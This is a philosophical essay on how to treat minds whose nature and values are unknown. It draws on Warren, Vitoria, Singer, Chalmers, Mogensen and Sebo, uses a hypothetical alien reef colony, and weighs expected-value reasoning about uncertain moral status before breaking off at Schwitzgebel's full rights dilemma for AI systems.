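# What We May Do to Minds We Do Not Understand, and What Shared Values Would Change

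## Meeting an unknown mind and what has to be decided

Moral philosophers have long asked how people ought to treat beings unlike themselves, such as animals, foreigners and, more speculatively, intelligent aliens. The question is hardest when we know almost nothing about the being's mind. Anyone who meets such a being has to decide, before understanding it, whether she may study it, move it, lie to it, change it, fight it or kill it. To answer, philosophers draw on work about moral status, self-defence, intervention, justice and the interpretation of other minds, and they often use thought experiments about aliens.

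One of these thought experiments comes from *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (Warren, 1973). A space traveller lands on an unknown planet and meets beings utterly unlike any he has seen or heard of. To behave morally, he has to decide whether they are people with full moral rights or something he can eat without guilt. Warren used the aliens to question the assumption that only humans can be people. Signs of religion, art, tools, weapons or shelters would be good evidence that the beings are people, but the absence of such signs would prove little, since people might have outgrown these things or never developed them. She proposed that the traits that matter most are consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness, and she assumed that the traveller could find out which of them the beings have.

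Suppose he does find out, and they are people. He now knows that he may not eat them, but not whether he may walk into their settlement, trade with them, mislead them about where he came from, lock up the one who keeps following him to the ship, or fight if they try to stop him leaving. Warren made a similar point about the foetus when she wrote that establishing its rights is "only the first step", and that finding a just solution where rights conflict is at least as essential. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, quotes her later account of what status involves, which is also modest: if an entity has moral status, we may not treat it in just any way we please. This account does not specify which treatment is ruled out.

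In a second example in Warren's article, alien scientists capture the same explorer and plan to break his body into cells, from which they will make several hundred thousand new people, each with his abilities and knowledge. Warren argues that he has every right to escape because the rights of an actual person outweigh those of any number of potential people. He would have this right even if the scientists wanted only a day of his freedom. Nobody in the story doubts that the captors are people, and the argument does not depend on whether they are. Warren does not say what the explorer may do to them while escaping.

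Spanish theologians had faced a real case of this kind. Francisco de Vitoria lectured on the conquest of the Americas in *De Indis* (*On the American Indians*), which the modern edition dates to January 1539. He began by asking whether the inhabitants had truly owned their lands and goods before the Spaniards came, and answered that they had, because they had the use of reason. Warren's traveller could have used the same sort of evidence he cited: ordered polities, marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops, a system of exchange and a kind of religion.

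He then asked by what title Spaniards could have taken possession of the country, given that its inhabitants were its true owners. He held that Spaniards may not make war on the inhabitants for refusing Christianity or punish them for sins against the law of nature. Spaniards may travel and trade there, and may defend themselves if the inhabitants respond to patient persuasion with force. But people who attack because armed strangers frighten them are innocent, so the Spaniards must do as little damage as they can and may not go on to plunder or seize cities.

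Kant was as sure as Vitoria that the inhabitants were people, but he thought visitors could demand less of them. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he complained that European colonisers "counted the inhabitants as nothing". He held that a stranger has a right to arrive and seek contact without meeting hostility, but no right to stay, and that his hosts may turn him away if that will not destroy him. Vitoria counted trade among the rights that Spaniards held under the law of nations, whereas Kant thought China and Japan wise to have kept European traders at the shore or under guard.

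### The terms

A being has *moral status* when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering we have some reason to avoid for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas a car has no moral status, so kicking it wrongs at most its owner. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, can define moral status more minimally, as having one's welfare counted in that total. Other theorists hold that moral status gives us reasons to act for the being's sake that come before any such total and may conflict with it.

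Many of these other theorists allow degrees of status. The highest degree, full moral status, carries a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even to save several others. The presumption can give way, perhaps when a very large number of lives is at stake, but there is still something to regret when it does. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), a chapter in a volume edited by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu, argues that any justification for harming a being with status must take the harm to that being into account. Beings with equal status may still be treated differently. On the usual view, for example, a seven-year-old has full moral status, but her parents may keep her indoors.

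A *moral patient* is any being with moral status, such as a newborn baby. A *moral agent* can act on moral reasons and answer for what it does, like an adult who borrows money and knows she ought to repay it. Most human adults are both, though the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan keeps "patient" for beings that cannot be agents. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, prefers the word "recipient" to "patient", and notes that for utilitarians animals are recipients without being agents. Haksar thinks nothing can be an agent without being a patient, unless we stretch "agent" to cover robots and corporations that feel nothing. A *person* is a being with the fullest moral status, and authors disagree about what it takes to be one.

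The terms *permission* and *claim* come from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out. You have permission to do something if and only if you have no duty not to do it. You may take a shell from the beach, for example, because you have no duty to leave it there. A permission covers only a particular act in particular circumstances, so permission to take the shell does not allow you to dig up the dune.

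A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. In Hohfeld's example, which notes from Pomona College reproduce, if X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off. An employee's claim to her wages rests on a contract, but a child's claim against abuse binds everyone without any agreement. At a first meeting, the two sides have promised each other nothing, so any duties the visitors have to the beings they meet must come from something other than an agreement.

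The holder of a claim can often waive it. A neighbour who invites you in for the evening waives his claim that you stay out. But the holder must have some understanding of what he is giving up. Some of Vitoria's contemporaries argued that the Americans had freely accepted the King of Spain as their lord. Vitoria replied that fear and ignorance spoil a choice, that the Spaniards were armed when they asked, and that the Americans may not have understood what the Spaniards wanted.

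*Liability* is the loss, through one's own conduct, of a claim not to be harmed in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates it with a man who is trying to kill another out of jealousy, and whom the victim can stop only by throwing a grenade. The victim does not wrong the attacker by throwing it. (Some philosophers deny that the attacker has lost anything. On their view he never had a claim against being killed in those circumstances.)

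In the trolley case, a bystander saves five people by turning a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills a workman. If this is permissible, it is as the lesser evil. The workman is not liable, because he has done nothing to lose his claim against being killed, and many people think that those harmed in this way should be compensated. Jonathan Quong, who writes on defensive harm, warns against confusing liability with permission. We may sometimes harm a being that is not liable, and we may be forbidden to kill an attacker who is, for instance if the grenade needed to stop him would also kill the family standing behind him.

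### Ignorance of nature and ignorance of values

Warren's traveller is concerned with a mind's *nature*, that is, whether it feels, reasons or has a self. He could also ask about its *values*, meaning what it wants and what rules it keeps. A person can know a good deal about either while knowing little about the other.

In *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Peter Singer describes asking his students whether it would be permissible for scientists to kill and dissect the stranded alien of the film *E.T.* for the sake of extremely interesting research. They unanimously say no. Singer likes the example partly because we have no history of eating E.T.'s kind to prejudice us. But it is also an easy case, because the audience has learned a lot about E.T., including that he gets homesick and that he feels for the frogs in a biology class. If they didn't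 know about the homesickness, they would have to wonder whether there was anyone there to wrong, and if they knew nothing of his attitude to other creatures, they might wonder whether the boy who befriends him was safe.

Tom Godwin's story *Cry from a Far Planet* opens with a page from an imaginary handbook for spacecraft crews that is wholly about the second worry. The handbook tells crews never to trust an alien, because a friendly smile and a menacing snarl both bare the teeth. It also forbids harming any alien except in self-defence, so the question of nature is more or less closed for its readers.

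| | Values known | Values unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nature known | Japan and the European traders of Kant's day. Each side knows that the other consists of people, and the traders know the rules of entry. | The inhabitants of the Americas as the first armed Spaniards come ashore. The strangers are plainly people. Nobody on the beach can tell what they have come for. |
| Nature unknown | A crab. It looks for food and shelter and runs from gulls. Whether it feels anything is in dispute. | Warren's traveller in the hour he lands. |

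According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, only a few people credit crustaceans with any moral status. If the doubters are right and nothing matters to the crab, it has aims only in the sense that a thermostat does. Saying that a creature *cares* about something therefore implies something about its nature, so the rows and columns are not quite independent, and most real cases fall somewhere between the cells. Singer describes an octopus in a rock pool near Melbourne that came to the edge, turned an eye on the people above and stretched a tentacle out of the water, as if to shake hands. He thinks the behavioural evidence that octopuses are conscious is very strong, but we don't know what this one wanted.

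Still, the distinction is worth keeping, because the two kinds of ignorance leave different questions open. If we do not know a mind's nature, we may not know whether we can wrong it at all. Even if we are sure that we can, without knowing its values we may have no idea what would wrong it, whether it has agreed to anything, or whether it is about to attack. Vitoria concluded that this last uncertainty could lead to a war that was just on both sides. If the Spaniards had a right to pass and meant no harm, but the inhabitants could not know this and tried to drive them out, the Spaniards would be in the right and the inhabitants would be acting in invincible ignorance.

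### The reef case

A survey crew on a planet that nobody has visited before needs a mineral. The only deposit within reach is in the seabed where a reef-like colony of some kind has grown. The colony repairs itself when storms damage it, and its parts exchange patterned light. When the crew sent down a probe, the colony took it apart.

None of this settles what the colony is. Starfish regrow lost arms without thinking about it, as far as anyone can tell, and few people would call fireflies' exchanges of patterned light conversation. The colony may have acted on the probe because it was curious, hungry, short of metal, or defending itself, or the effect may have been a physical process with no motive behind it. Only some of these explanations imply a mind, and those that do imply quite different wants.

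The crew also lacks some of the usual means of finding out. Singer points out that we recognise suffering in other creatures by analogy with our own, from similar nervous systems and behaviour, and that common descent strengthens the analogy. Our last shared ancestor with the octopus was already remote, a worm-like creature that lived 600 million years ago. We presumably share no ancestor with the colony, and the crew has not found anything it could call a nervous system, so it has only behaviour to go on. The crew is therefore in the same position as Warren's traveller, except that it cannot assume, as Warren does for him, that it can find out what it needs to know.

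What could the crew do? Here are its options, roughly from the least invasive to the most:

1. Watch. Record the light and the repairs from a distance.
2. Signal. Play the colony's patterns back to it, or try new ones. A signal meant to mislead, such as a copied alarm that drives the colony off the deposit, belongs here too, though it may need a different justification from an honest one.
3. Enter. Send another probe, or a diver, in among the branches.
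4. Take. Remove the mineral, or a piece of the colony for study.
5. Confine. Fence the colony in, or move it to a tank or another stretch of seabed.
6. Alter. Change how the colony works, so that it no longer dismantles probes or no longer grows on the deposit.
7. Kill. Dredge the seabed with the colony on it.

Some of these acts may be permissible when others are not. A neighbour who invites you in has not given you permission to take her belongings, and parents who may keep a child indoors may not do whatever they like to her. A good argument for watching the colony does not necessarily justify entering it, and a reason not to kill it may or may not also rule out moving it a kilometre along the coast.

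This ranking is rough, and the facts could change it. If the colony builds its branches out of the mineral, taking the mineral might slowly kill it. A bright enough signal could injure the colony more than a careful diver would. It is also debatable whether altering a mind is milder than killing it, particularly if the altered colony welcomes the dredge.

It is also unclear whether the colony made itself liable to some defensive harm by destroying the crew's probe. The colony may not be an agent, the destruction may not have wronged anybody, and the crew had sent the probe in uninvited. Nor does the case specify how badly the crew needs the mineral. It might be the only means of repairing the ship and getting home alive, or it might just help fill a mining company's quota, and an act that is permissible for a stranded crew may not be permissible for the company.

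## What would give an unknown mind moral status

The survey crew may never learn much about the colony, but it could at least work out which facts to look for. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) propose that anyone who thinks one being deserves more moral consideration than another must be able to name a relevant difference between them, or we may suspect her of bias. They add that only psychological and social differences are relevant in themselves, so a being's body and inner architecture matter only through their effects on what it can think and feel and how it relates to others. If they are right, the colony's apparent lack of a nervous system could count against its moral status only as evidence that nothing on the reef thinks or feels.

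### The marks of a person

Warren's definitions of her five traits are stricter than the everyday meanings of the words. She defines reasoning as a developed capacity to solve new and fairly complex problems. She defines communication as the ability to send messages on indefinitely many topics, so a bird with a dozen fixed calls would not qualify. Activity is self-motivated only if it is relatively free of both genetic and direct external control. Self-awareness may be "racial" rather than individual, so a creature that thinks of itself only as one of its kind could have it. Consciousness includes, in particular, the capacity to feel pain.

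A being does not need all five traits to be a person. Warren thinks that consciousness and reasoning alone "may well" be enough, and that together with self-motivated activity they quite probably are. She is certain only that a being with none of the five is not a person, which was all she needed for her argument about the foetus. Beings in between have a stronger case for a right to life the more they resemble a person in the five traits, so a human-looking face or detectable brain activity does not help. Her rule does not settle the case of a being that reasons, acts and talks but has no experiences, because it has several of the traits but lacks consciousness, one of the two she thought might be enough together.

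Furlan (2022), in *Mary Anne Warren and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*, contrasts Warren with more cautious philosophers, and Warren does make strong claims. She writes that anyone who called a being with none of the five traits a person would show that he had no notion of what a person is. If her opponents rejected the criteria, she would not know what further arguments could convince them. This makes the list look suspect as a test for aliens. Her standard example of a person is a normal adult, so the traits may simply describe the adults she knew. Aliens could have a different list and call it obvious too.

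The criteria also seem to exclude too much. Newborn babies lack most of the traits, and in a 1982 postscript Warren accepted that killing one is not, strictly, murder. She still thought it almost always wrong in her own society, partly because babies, like dolphins and chimpanzees, come so close to being persons, and partly because other people want to adopt them or would rather pay for orphanages than let them die. But she held that killing a baby is not necessarily wrong in a society too poor to care for it without endangering the people it already has. Most people think a baby's claim to life doesn't depend on other people, and anyone who thinks so will conclude that the criteria leave something out. The problem is worse for the colony, because Warren's point about people wanting to adopt babies doesn't apply to it.

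In later work, Warren argued that moral status rises with the relevant traits only up to a ceiling, beyond which extra intelligence or self-awareness adds nothing. Without a ceiling, a mind much cleverer than ours might outrank us. She defended the ceiling partly on practical grounds, since few of us could hope to live well without the rights that go with full status. Lovering objects that this argument contradicts her own account, on which a being's needs matter in their own right, and that a racist could use the same reasoning to reserve full status for whites. If status depended on what suits those who grant it, a mining company could likewise withhold it from anything that grew on top of a deposit.

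Three years after Warren's article, the philosopher Michael Tooley published an essay that asked whether extraterrestrial intelligences would be persons. His answer, quoted in *Extraterrestrial Persons* (Drees 1990), was that an alien would have to be conscious and be capable of self-consciousness, of imagining a future for itself, and of having desires about its own continued existence. By this standard, an alien that felt severe pain but could not imagine its own future would not be a person.

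Tooley thought we could in principle find out whether an alien had these capacities, whatever our theory of the mind. A behaviourist, who thinks having a mind means behaving in certain complex ways, need only observe the alien's behaviour. An identity theorist, who thinks mental states are states of the nervous system, can examine the alien's nervous system. A dualist, who thinks minds are private and non-physical, must already have some reason for believing that other people have minds, such as their similarity to her, and can apply the same reason to aliens.

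Drees finds this rather trivial, because it amounts to saying that aliens very similar to us would be persons. If they are not similar, the identity theorist has no matching brain states to look for, and the dualist knows too little about alien bodies to tell whether a mind would explain anything. Only the behaviourist can still proceed. The philosopher Roland Puccetti had expected convergent evolution to make aliens much like us, but Drees doubts that we can infer much about species on different planets from convergence between species on Earth.

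Drees also doubts that we need to settle the matter before acting well. He says that if we found a spaceship full of frozen aliens, we ought to treat them as we would be expected to treat humans, because we would want the same treatment ourselves. This reasoning works for the aliens because somebody evidently built and boarded the spaceship. The reef crew cannot apply it to the colony until they have some reason to think the colony can like anything.

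### The sentience view

Peter Singer's criterion is much simpler. His view, which he applies to aliens in his Nautilus essay, can be set out like this:

1. How bad suffering is depends only on its intensity and duration, and not on the species or planet of the being that suffers. The same goes for how good enjoyment is.
2. So if a being can suffer or enjoy things, its suffering and enjoyment count as much as similar amounts of ours.
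3. The being need not also be intelligent, self-aware or able to communicate. Human infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities would fail such a test, and their interests surely count.
4. A being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests to count.
5. So a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient.

The first three premises come from the essay. The fourth appears in Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he writes that the capacity for suffering and enjoyment is "a prerequisite for having interests at all". Chalmers quotes this line in *Sentience and Moral Status*.

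Premises 1 to 3 conflict with Warren and Tooley less than they seem to. Warren can agree that an animal's pain matters while denying that the animal is a person, and she thought it wrong to kill chimpanzees for sport. The premises do rule out the idea that a being has to be clever before its pain counts, and the example of infants is a strong reason to reject that idea.

Premise 4 is harder to defend. Chalmers tests it with beings he calls philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*. They are conscious, and they perceive, think and act much as we do, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. They still have projects, such as advancing science or helping their neighbours, which they pursue because they judge them important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save yourself an hour's drive, and that killing a Vulcan is roughly as serious as killing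 a human. If he is right, sentience is not necessary even for full moral status.

Not everyone will share that judgement, so Chalmers adds an argument about people with a very narrow emotional range. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be odd if a Vulcan, who feels only slightly less, didn't matter at all. If they matter only a fraction as much, then a placid person matters less than an excitable one, which he thinks is obviously false. A defender of Singer could answer that placid people have the same status as everyone else but have less at stake in some choices. Chalmers's own view faces a similar problem, because he is inclined to think that consciousness is necessary for moral status, and consciousness too might dwindle to almost nothing before it disappears.

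Another objection is that Vulcans could not want anything. On some theories, desiring something partly involves feeling pleasure at getting it or expecting to get it. Kant suggested in his lectures that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know every object without being moved by any of them. Chalmers replies that we do many mundane things without feeling anything about them, and that neuroscientists distinguish a system for "wanting" from a system for "liking" and argue that either can operate without the other. These points make Vulcans more plausible, but they do not show that Vulcans' wants matter morally.

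Consciousness alone does not seem to be why the Vulcans matter. Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, borrows an example from Andrew Lee of an organism fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is a faint brightness now and then. It has no thoughts, emotions or desires. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Mogensen said he was inclined to think that this creature has no claim on us. He agrees with Chalmers that the Vulcans do have a claim on us, but he doesn't think they have it just because they are conscious.

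### Goals without experience

Unlike the sea-floor creature, Vulcans have goals and the intelligence to pursue them. If that is why they matter, they might still matter without experience. Chalmers considers this case too, using what philosophers call zombies, which are as much like conscious humans as possible but have no experience. He would save one conscious human rather than five zombies. He is unsure whether to save one conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies, but in practice he would let the chicken die, partly because he might be wrong about zombies.

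These judgements are hard to reconcile. Experiencing a flicker of brightness does not seem to give the sea-floor creature any moral claim on us, yet experience without any good or bad feeling is supposed to make a great moral difference between a Vulcan and a zombie with the same goals. Perhaps experience and goals matter only in combination, but that would need explaining.

*Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen 2024) approaches moral status through welfare, meaning how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. On one leading theory, which Singer held in 1993 before he turned to a theory based on pleasure, welfare is getting what you want. But wants need not be conscious. Mogensen wants a holiday in the Seychelles even when he isn't thinking about it. If a being with no consciousness at all can have wants, it seems that its life can go well or badly, and so that it can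 matter morally.

But this argument also applies to corporations, which have aims and act on them. "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung," Mogensen writes. He therefore distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is being motivated to bring it about, from wanting it in the attitudinal sense, which is finding the prospect appealing. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what she wants in the behavioural sense, but she gives up something she wanted in the attitudinal sense, and we naturally say she made a sacrifice. Mogensen concludes that only attitudinal desires bear on welfare, and that they involve emotion or some other positive feeling-like state, or at least a disposition to have one.

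Mogensen argues that emotions can occur without consciousness, so this need not make consciousness a requirement again. A being with unconscious emotions could then be better or worse off, although far fewer beings would qualify than if having any goal were enough. His conclusion depends on assuming, as he does for the sake of argument, that getting what you want is good for you and that anything for which things can be good is a subject of welfare. In *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, Levy (2020) similarly argues that mental states which may have no felt quality can provide much of the basis for insects' moral standing.

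Singer's defenders can reply that nothing can go badly for a being that has no feelings. If a zombie's plan fails, that is no misfortune for the zombie, just as a cold room is no misfortune for a broken thermostat. This reply is convincing about thermostats and probably about Samsung. It is less convincing against Mogensen, who agrees that a being must be for or against things in some emotional way and denies only that it must experience this. To answer him, a defender of the sentience view has to show that an unfelt emotion is not really an emotion, or that it cannot make anything bad for the being that has it. Mogensen has to persuade people that it could be worth relieving a fear that nobody feels.

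A being might also have moral status for reasons unrelated to welfare. In the interview, Mogensen suggests that autonomy, roughly the capacity to direct one's life by rational reflection, might be enough. We might have a duty not to interfere with an autonomous being's choices even if nothing could benefit or harm it. The reply about feeling doesn't answer this suggestion, which doesn't assume that interference makes the being worse off. But Mogensen suspects that autonomy requires consciousness, because a rational agent's beliefs need some justification and experience may provide it.

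### Aliens who judge us

In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith imagines aliens who prize being "schmonscious" the way we prize being conscious. This requires a precise arrangement in how a mind inspects itself. The aliens examine us, fail to find the arrangement, and conclude that we do not count. We would protest that we have plans, that we understand what they are doing, and that we are asking them to stop. But an intelligent agent without consciousness could make the same protest to us. Carlsmith therefore thinks that a focus on consciousness fits poorly with the golden rule.

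We could also protest that it hurts. Someone who holds the sentience view will say that the pain is what matters, and that the aliens are overlooking something bad whether or not they have a word for it. The aliens might say the same about our indifference to whatever goes on in schmonscious minds. Whether the two positions are really alike depends on what consciousness is. If it is a deep fact about a being, beyond its physical organisation, then the aliens have missed something real and the line we draw at consciousness is not arbitrary. If "conscious" is more like "alive", a label for a cluster of physical capacities with blurred edges, our line looks more like theirs.

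In the Forethought interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith calls the second possibility probably the most comfortable position for someone with a scientific outlook, but says he cannot bring himself to believe it. Kammerer argues in *Ethics without sentience* that if materialism is true of the mind, consciousness is probably not especially important morally. Leonard Dung has defended the sentience view against him, and Kammerer maintains his position in a reply, *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

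Mogensen illustrates the worry with an example. Every morning, a man in a cabin sees a blurred shape on a distant mountainside and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shape is always a deer, until one morning it is a robot deer. There may be no answer to whether the robot is "one of those", because he never settled whether he meant deer or anything that looks like a deer from his cabin. When we think of pain as "that horrible feeling", what we mean may be just as unsettled. There might then be no fact about whether a creature built very differently from us has the same feeling, however much we learned about it.

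Carlsmith says he is unusually open to the idea that unconscious agents matter, though his case does not prove that they do. He tentatively suggests basing moral status not on consciousness but on some mixture of agency, cognitive sophistication and whether the being would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. He admits that this needs much more work, if only to explain why thermostats don't have moral status.

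### Whether good values are a condition

Warren, Tooley and Singer disagree about what gives a being moral status, but none of them asks whether its aims are good or resemble ours. A torturer can have all five of Warren's traits. Tooley comes closest to requiring a particular value, since he requires the capacity to have desires about one's own survival, but a being could have that capacity and not mind dying. On Singer's view, a cruel creature's pain is as bad as a kind one's if it is as intense and lasts as long. His students may have warmed to E.T. because he felt for the frogs, but they would have had the same reason not to dissect him if he had felt nothing for them.

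Good values do matter in some versions of the later theories. Some philosophers think that getting what you want benefits you only if it is worth wanting, so a mind that wanted only worthless things would gain nothing from getting them. Some also think that a being is autonomous only if it values what is really valuable, though Mogensen describes this as one of the more controversial requirements for autonomy. On either view, a mind with terrible aims could lack one basis for moral status, but its pain would still count if it can feel pain.

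So a mind can matter morally and still want terrible things. As Carlsmith writes, "people with souls can still be enemy soldiers". If the colony turned out to enjoy killing divers, the crew might have strong reasons to avoid it or fight it, but that would not show that the colony's suffering was unimportant. Helpful behavior would not establish that the colony matters, either. A mechanism with no experience, emotion or goals of its own might return every lost diver to the surface, and by these criteria it would have no moral status.

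### What the crew should look for

The colony's repairs may be under the equivalent of genetic control. Taking the probe apart is more interesting, because the colony can never have met one before. If it used a different and better method the second time, the crew would have some evidence of reasoning in Warren's sense. Light patterns that varied without limit and followed changing subjects would suggest communication. But the crew could learn all this and still not know whether the colony feels pain. They would have good evidence that it is an agent and little evidence that it has experiences, and the criteria conflict most in cases of this kind.

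The crew also does not know how many minds it is dealing with. Drees points out that alien life might be more symbiotic than we are, as termites are, and that biological individuality may differ elsewhere. Cutting off a branch for study might be like taking a biopsy if the whole reef has one mind, but closer to abduction if each branch has its own.

What the crew owes the colony would depend on why the colony matters. If it feels pain but has no plans, moving it a kilometre along the coast might be acceptable, provided the crew could do so painlessly and the new seabed suited it equally well. If it is like a Vulcan, dredging it up would be about as serious as killing a person, even if done painlessly. If it governs itself but nothing can benefit or harm it, even a careful move to a better site might wrong it, because the crew would be overriding its choice. If it has no experience, emotions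 or aims of its own, none of these criteria gives the crew a reason to spare it for its own sake. It might still have some status on a view Chalmers mentions, that trees and other living systems matter in their own right although they are not conscious.

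## How to act when moral status is uncertain

The crew may watch the colony for a year and still not know whether they can wrong it. Meanwhile, they have to decide what to do about the mineral, and leaving it in place is also a decision. *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo 2018) compares three rules for acting when we are unsure whether a being is sentient. An incautionary rule permits us to treat it as non-sentient. A precautionary rule requires us to treat it as sentient. Under an expected-value rule, we multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Sebo finds the last two more plausible than the first. Following the incautionary rule would be like demolishing a building without checking whether anyone was inside.

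### The argument from unequal risks

The crew could make two different mistakes. If they spare a colony that is no more a mind than a rusting pipe, they commit a false positive. If they dredge through a mind, they commit a false negative. Danaher, in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* (2023), sets out a common argument that the false negative is so much worse that we ought to guard against it. For the reef, it runs like this:

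1. The crew can dredge the deposit or leave it alone, and they are unsure which is morally acceptable.
2. The answer depends on whether the colony has moral status, which they do not know.
3. If it has, dredging is clearly wrong and leaving it alone is acceptable.
4. If it has not, both choices are acceptable, but the crew gains little by dredging.
5. One ought to minimise expected moral costs.
6. So the crew ought to leave the colony alone.

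Other writers have made versions of this argument about animals, foetuses and robots, and they can point to some terrible false negatives. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) begins with Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 with an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and never told her about her feeding tube. When she could use a keyboard again, she reported that the suction through her mouth had frightened her and that she had tried to hold her breath to get away from the pain. In 1994 a task force of five American medical societies stated flatly that patients in a persistent vegetative state are unaware and cannot suffer. Birch thinks this view was reasonable but held too confidently, since the science of consciousness was at such an early stage.

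These cases show that experts can be too sure that a being has no experience, but not how likely it is that the colony on the reef has any. Bainbridge had a human brain and a human past, which is a strong reason to expect experience, and the colony has neither.

The argument also depends heavily on premise 4, which is plausible if the mineral would only help to fill a company's quota. If the crew needs the mineral to get home alive, they gain a great deal by dredging, and the argument as it stands does not apply to them.

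Danaher objects that people who use the argument rarely consider the harm of a false positive. Any time or resources we give to something without moral status could have gone to someone who has it. One might reply that concern grows with use, as a parent's love grows with a second child. Danaher, who has two children, would like to believe this, but points out that a parent's time is still limited, so the first child gets less of it.

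Danaher also cites a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues, who asked about a thousand Americans, recruited online, to place various beings and things in circles of moral concern. Around a third placed animals and parts of nature ahead of marginalised human beings. Those who favoured nature showed as much total concern as those who favoured humans. Danaher concludes that where a high moral status is in question, including too much may be riskier than including too little.

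The study only weakly supports this. Its sample was not representative, as Rottman stressed, and it compared different people, so it does not show that someone who starts to care about a reef will care less about her neighbours. It also measured where people placed things in a diagram, not what they would give up. Besides, Danaher's conclusion is about artificial beings, and it rests partly on the idea that we can avoid wronging them by not making them. He notes that animals and people exist whatever we choose, and the same is true of the colony. He is still right that we should count what we would lose by sparing it.

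### The reef case with numbers

Suppose dredging would do 100 units of wrong if the colony has moral status and none if it does not. If the crew leave the deposit, they and their employer lose 5 units. If *p* is the probability that the colony has moral status, the expected wrong of dredging is 100 × *p*. The crew should abstain when this is more than 5, so when *p* is above 5 per cent. More generally, they should abstain when *p* is greater than the loss from abstaining divided by the wrong that dredging would do if the colony has moral status.

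| Cost of leaving the deposit | Abstain if *p* is above | At 3 per cent | At 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5: a supply ship will bring the mineral next month | 0.5 per cent | Abstain | Abstain |
| 5: the company misses its quota | 5 per cent | Dredge | Abstain |
| 40: the crew gets home, but with lasting injuries | 40 per cent | Dredge | Dredge |
| 300: three stranded people die, at 100 units each | No probability is high enough | Dredge | Dredge |

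The threshold also depends on the act. If shifting the colony along the coast would do it only 10 units of wrong, and forgoing the move would still mean a loss of 5, the crew may shift it unless *p* is above 50 per cent. With the same evidence, then, the crew might have to refrain from dredging the colony but be free to move it.

The method helps the crew see what they disagree about. One member may think a mind is unlikely, while another may think it is likely but that the mineral is essential. But the calculation goes wrong in at least three places.

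**Tiny probabilities.** There may be a minute chance that rocks are conscious and that we hurt them whenever we stand on them. Danaher answers that the expected-value calculation can handle this, because the chance is so small and the benefit of walking about is so large. That works for one rock, but suppose the colony has a billion polyps, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a separate mind with a full claim to life. The expected wrong of dredging is then 100 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 100,000 units. This is far more than any cost in the table, so the decision rests on a guess that nobody can check.

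One could ignore chances below some threshold, as the philosopher Dan Moller suggests we do in other decisions. Danaher is not entirely satisfied with this, since somebody must still set the threshold. In *The Moral Circle*, Sebo sets it at one in a thousand, so a being with at least that chance of mattering should get at least some consideration. *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (Sebo 2024) describes this as a minimum people can agree on while they keep arguing about beings with a one-in-a-million chance. If it is treated as a cut-off, though, small risks can add up unnoticed. A company that dredged two thousand reefs, each with a one-in-two-thousand chance of being a mind, could ignore the risk every time and would, on average, destroy one mind.

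The figure of 100 units was invented. Suppose the crew can only place the wrong between 50 and 500 units. If a missed quota is a loss of 5 units, the threshold lies anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. If their estimates of *p* run from 1 to 20 per cent, the calculation does not settle what they should do. More decimal places would not help, because the crew has no common measure for a missed quota and the death of an alien.

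**Rights that do not trade off.** According to the last row of the table, three stranded people may dredge a colony that they *know* to be a person, because 300 is more than 100. Yet full moral status is supposed to carry a strong presumption against killing a being even to save several others. Giving the violation of a right infinite weight would rule out any act with even a small chance of violating one, including driving a car. People who believe in such rights therefore need to say how much risk of violating one counts as a violation. Danaher concedes that the argument from unequal risks leans towards consequentialism here, since anyone who follows it minimises moral harm, whatever theory they use to decide what counts as harm.

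### Full rights, no rights and part-rights

In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) says that a being has debatable personhood if it might be our moral equal but might equally well fall far short. This describes our evidence more than the being itself, so others who knew more might find nothing to debate. His examples are future machines, but the definition also fits the colony.

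If we deny full rights to a being whose moral status is uncertain and it is a person, we might enslave or kill it. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI system that costs 10 dollars a month to run and has a 15 per cent chance of being a person. Its owner wants to delete it and spend the money on a Disney subscription. He compares this to rolling a die for the right to watch some films, when somebody nearby will die if it lands on 1. Rolling the die would be heinous, even though it would probably harm no one.

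If we grant full rights and the being is not a person, we may sacrifice real people for nothing. In his second example, a fire threatens six robots in one room and five humans in another, and there is time to empty only one. Anyone who treats the robots as equals has to save them and let the humans die, and may discover later that the robots were not conscious.

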